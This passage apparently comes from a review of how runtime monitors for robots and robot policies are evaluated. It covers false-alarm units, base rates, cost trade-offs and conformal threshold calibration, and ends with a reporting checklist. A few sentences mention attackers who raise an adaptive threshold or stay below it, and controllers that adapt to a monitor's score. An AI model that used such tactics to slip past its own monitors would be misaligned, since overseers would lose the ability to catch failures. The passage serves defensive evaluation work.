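A detector can also have a short delay by chance. When the change occurred only with the main engine, CUSUM was the fastest detector, at 146 steps on average, but its AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Many of its alarms were probably false alarms that happened to come after the disturbance began. The paper's delay tables do not give the false-alarm rate at the same thresholds, so readers cannot rule this out for other detectors either.

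CUSUM was not the best at detecting the gradual change, although in theory it should do well on small, lasting shifts. Its total tended to rise during clean runs, probably because a lander's readings change as it descends and this version compared them with a fixed average. The good results for time-series features agree with an earlier study by Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), who found that these features could reveal time-correlated disturbances that leading detectors missed. The benchmark's exact ranking may not apply to other machines, because it comes from one simulated lander with one controller. None of the disturbances came from an attacker trying to avoid detection.

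### Errors per decision, per run and per program

The rates in that table are far too high for a robot that stops at the first alarm. If a monitor flagged 17 per cent of clean steps, almost no clean run would finish. Even a tiny error rate per decision adds up over a run, as the calculation for RoboCop showed.

Take a hypothetical monitor with the same independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm per decision, but only 20 decisions a second. A four-minute run contains 4,800 decisions, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

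$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{4800} \approx 0.38$$

The monitor is right on 99.99 per cent of clean decisions but stops 38 per cent of clean runs. If the false alarms came in bursts of ten, it would stop only about 5 per cent of clean runs at the same error rate per decision. A reader therefore needs the run length and some measure of how the false alarms cluster to convert one rate into the other.

The choice of unit can change which monitor looks better. In the simulated tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the recurrent version of SAFE had a higher AUC than logpZO for whole runs (0.923 against 0.904) but a lower one for individual moments (0.851 against 0.888).

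RoboCop's main results use another unit, the control program. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per program could mean that one honest program in 20 never gets to run, whereas the same rate per run could mean that every honest program usually works but sometimes stops for no reason. A reader cannot calculate the per-run rate from the per-program rate. An average time between false alarms is easier to convert to a rate per run. One of the power-grid detectors is reported to average 947,000 steps between false alarms. If its alarm rate is constant, a run of 4,800 steps would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

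Some methods limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of monitoring. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a monitor that starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the readings have changed. During normal operation no bet is favourable, so the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 per cent, however long the monitor runs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) gives a similar limit for a full episode when the monitor checks a learned safety envelope. Simple versions with fixed bets lose money during normal operation, so they may take longer to detect an attack that starts late.

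### When attacks are rare

Even a low false-alarm rate per run can produce mostly false alarms. In a second hypothetical calculation, an attacker targets one run in 1,000, and the monitor has 98 per cent recall and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per run. Out of 100,000 runs, it catches 98 of the 100 attacks and raises false alarms on 4,995 of the 99,900 clean runs. The share of alarms that are correct is

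$$\frac{98}{98 + 4{,}995} \approx 0.02$$

Perfect recall would hardly change this. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent for half of the alarms to be correct.

Stefan Axelsson described this problem, the base-rate fallacy, for computer intrusion detection in 2000. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), researchers still don't clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision but warns that precision is misleading if the test contains too many attacks, as RoboCop's test probably did.

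A monitor with 2 per cent precision may still be worth using. In the example, there are about 51 false alarms for every attack caught. If catching an attack prevents all the damage, the monitor pays for itself when that damage costs more than 51 false stops. More generally, if a fraction p of runs go wrong, the monitor catches a fraction d of them, each catch saves S and each false stop costs C, then stopping is worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate f satisfies

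$$f < \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{C}$$

*RESCUE* applied a detailed version of this formula to simulated robot arms. A correct stop saved the time a failing arm would have wasted, while a false stop required a reset and another attempt. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs. A real monitor tuned for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate was worse than having no monitor. The calculation did not include damage to equipment or injuries to people, which would raise the limit on false alarms.

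### Thresholds from clean runs

Many of the monitors for robot arms set their thresholds by conformal prediction. In its simplest form, the designer collects n clean runs and records the monitor's highest score in each. To limit false alarms to a share α of runs, the designer sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a limit of 5 per cent, k is 95. If a new clean run resembles the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the order, and only five of those places are above the threshold. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives this guarantee for STAC, where it covers a false alarm at any point in a new successful run.

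*ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on monitoring for industrial maintenance, notes that the guarantee requires at least 1/α − 1 clean runs. A 10 per cent limit therefore needs nine runs, and a 5 per cent limit needs the 19 already mentioned. Jadhav and colleagues had only five calibration runs for each sequence of real robot runs, too few to guarantee their 10 per cent target. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses an ordinary percentile without the n + 1 correction, so its designers call the resulting limit approximate. The guarantee in *SentryVLA* (2026) covers a single proposed action, not a whole run.

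The guarantee is only an average over calibration sets, as *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) also stresses, so a correctly calibrated monitor can still exceed the limit. If many designers each collected 19 runs and used the highest score as the threshold, their average false-alarm rate would be 5 per cent, but about one in seven would have a monitor with a true rate above 10 per cent. With 99 runs each and the same average rate, only about one in 40 would.

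Testing the finished monitor requires further clean runs. If it raises no false alarms in n independent runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be near 3/n, because a monitor with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record. The limits given earlier for perfect records roughly follow this rule. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, as the example of rare attacks requires, would take about 3,000 clean runs without a false alarm, or 200 hours at four minutes each.

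Error rates from small tests with some false alarms are just as uncertain. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports false alarms on 13 per cent of successful runs on a real robot, but there were only eight such runs. One false alarm in eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3 to 53 per cent.

#### Missed attacks and changed conditions

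Conformal calibration gives no guarantee about missed attacks because it uses no attacked runs. A monitor that gave each run a random score would also meet a 5 per cent limit on false alarms, but it would catch only about 5 per cent of attacks. *ConfGuard* notes that a poor prediction model reduces its own method's detection without breaking the false-alarm guarantee.

Even that guarantee can fail if the robot or its surroundings change, because new runs then no longer resemble the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and different operators as possible causes. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a threshold intended to flag 10 per cent of a robot policy's planning decisions flagged 39 per cent on another set of tasks. Within the same set of tasks, the share flagged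 also rose from 15.6 per cent during ordinary runs to 33.3 per cent when the controller adapted to the score. If a monitor slows or redirects a robot, its false alarms should therefore be measured while it does so.

Jadhav and colleagues tried to correct both the threshold and the scores during use. A fixed monitor's AUC fell from 0.62 on its original task to 0.54 after the robot arm switched to a new task or policy version. A new threshold could not fix this, because the monitor was ranking failed and successful runs almost at random. Updating the last layer of its network after every run raised the AUC to 0.66, which is still far from reliable.

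The threshold rises by 0.045 after a false alarm and falls by 0.005 after a successful run without one, so it should settle where about one successful run in ten causes an alarm. In theory, the average false-alarm rate after 1,000 successful runs is within about two percentage points of that target. In simulation, the rate stayed near the target except when two changes happened together. However, the method places no limit on missed failures, and it needs the correct outcome of every run. An attacker might also push the threshold up before the real attack by making many successful runs look unusual.

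### What a report needs to contain

A reader can compare two monitors only if the tests answer the same questions. A useful report would include:

- The unit of every error rate, the number of decisions per second, the length of a run and the number of runs behind each percentage.
- False alarms on clean runs, including harmless surprises such as a wet floor, with a confidence interval.
- Missed attacks for each type and speed of attack, with a stated deadline and a separate count of alarms raised before the failure, as in the study by Podolinsky and colleagues.
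- Detection delays that include the misses. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) gives a missed failure the longest possible delay and combines delay with precision, because a detector that always raises an alarm at the first step has no delay at all.
- The method and data used to set the threshold, which the designer should fix before the final test.
- The expected frequency of attacks outside the laboratory, and the precision at that frequency.
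- The specification, evidence window, discount factor, rewards and other training settings, along with the spread of results across independently trained monitors.
- Results for simple rules and ordinary classifiers that receive the same observations and labels, at the same false-alarm rate.
- The greatest harm caused by an attacker who knows the monitor and tries to stay below its threshold.
- The number of tasks the robot completes with and without the monitor, and what happens after each alarm.

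Designers could also publish the monitor's score at every step and the start time of each attack. Readers could then calculate the errors and delays at any threshold and adjust the precision for their own estimate of how often attacks occur.
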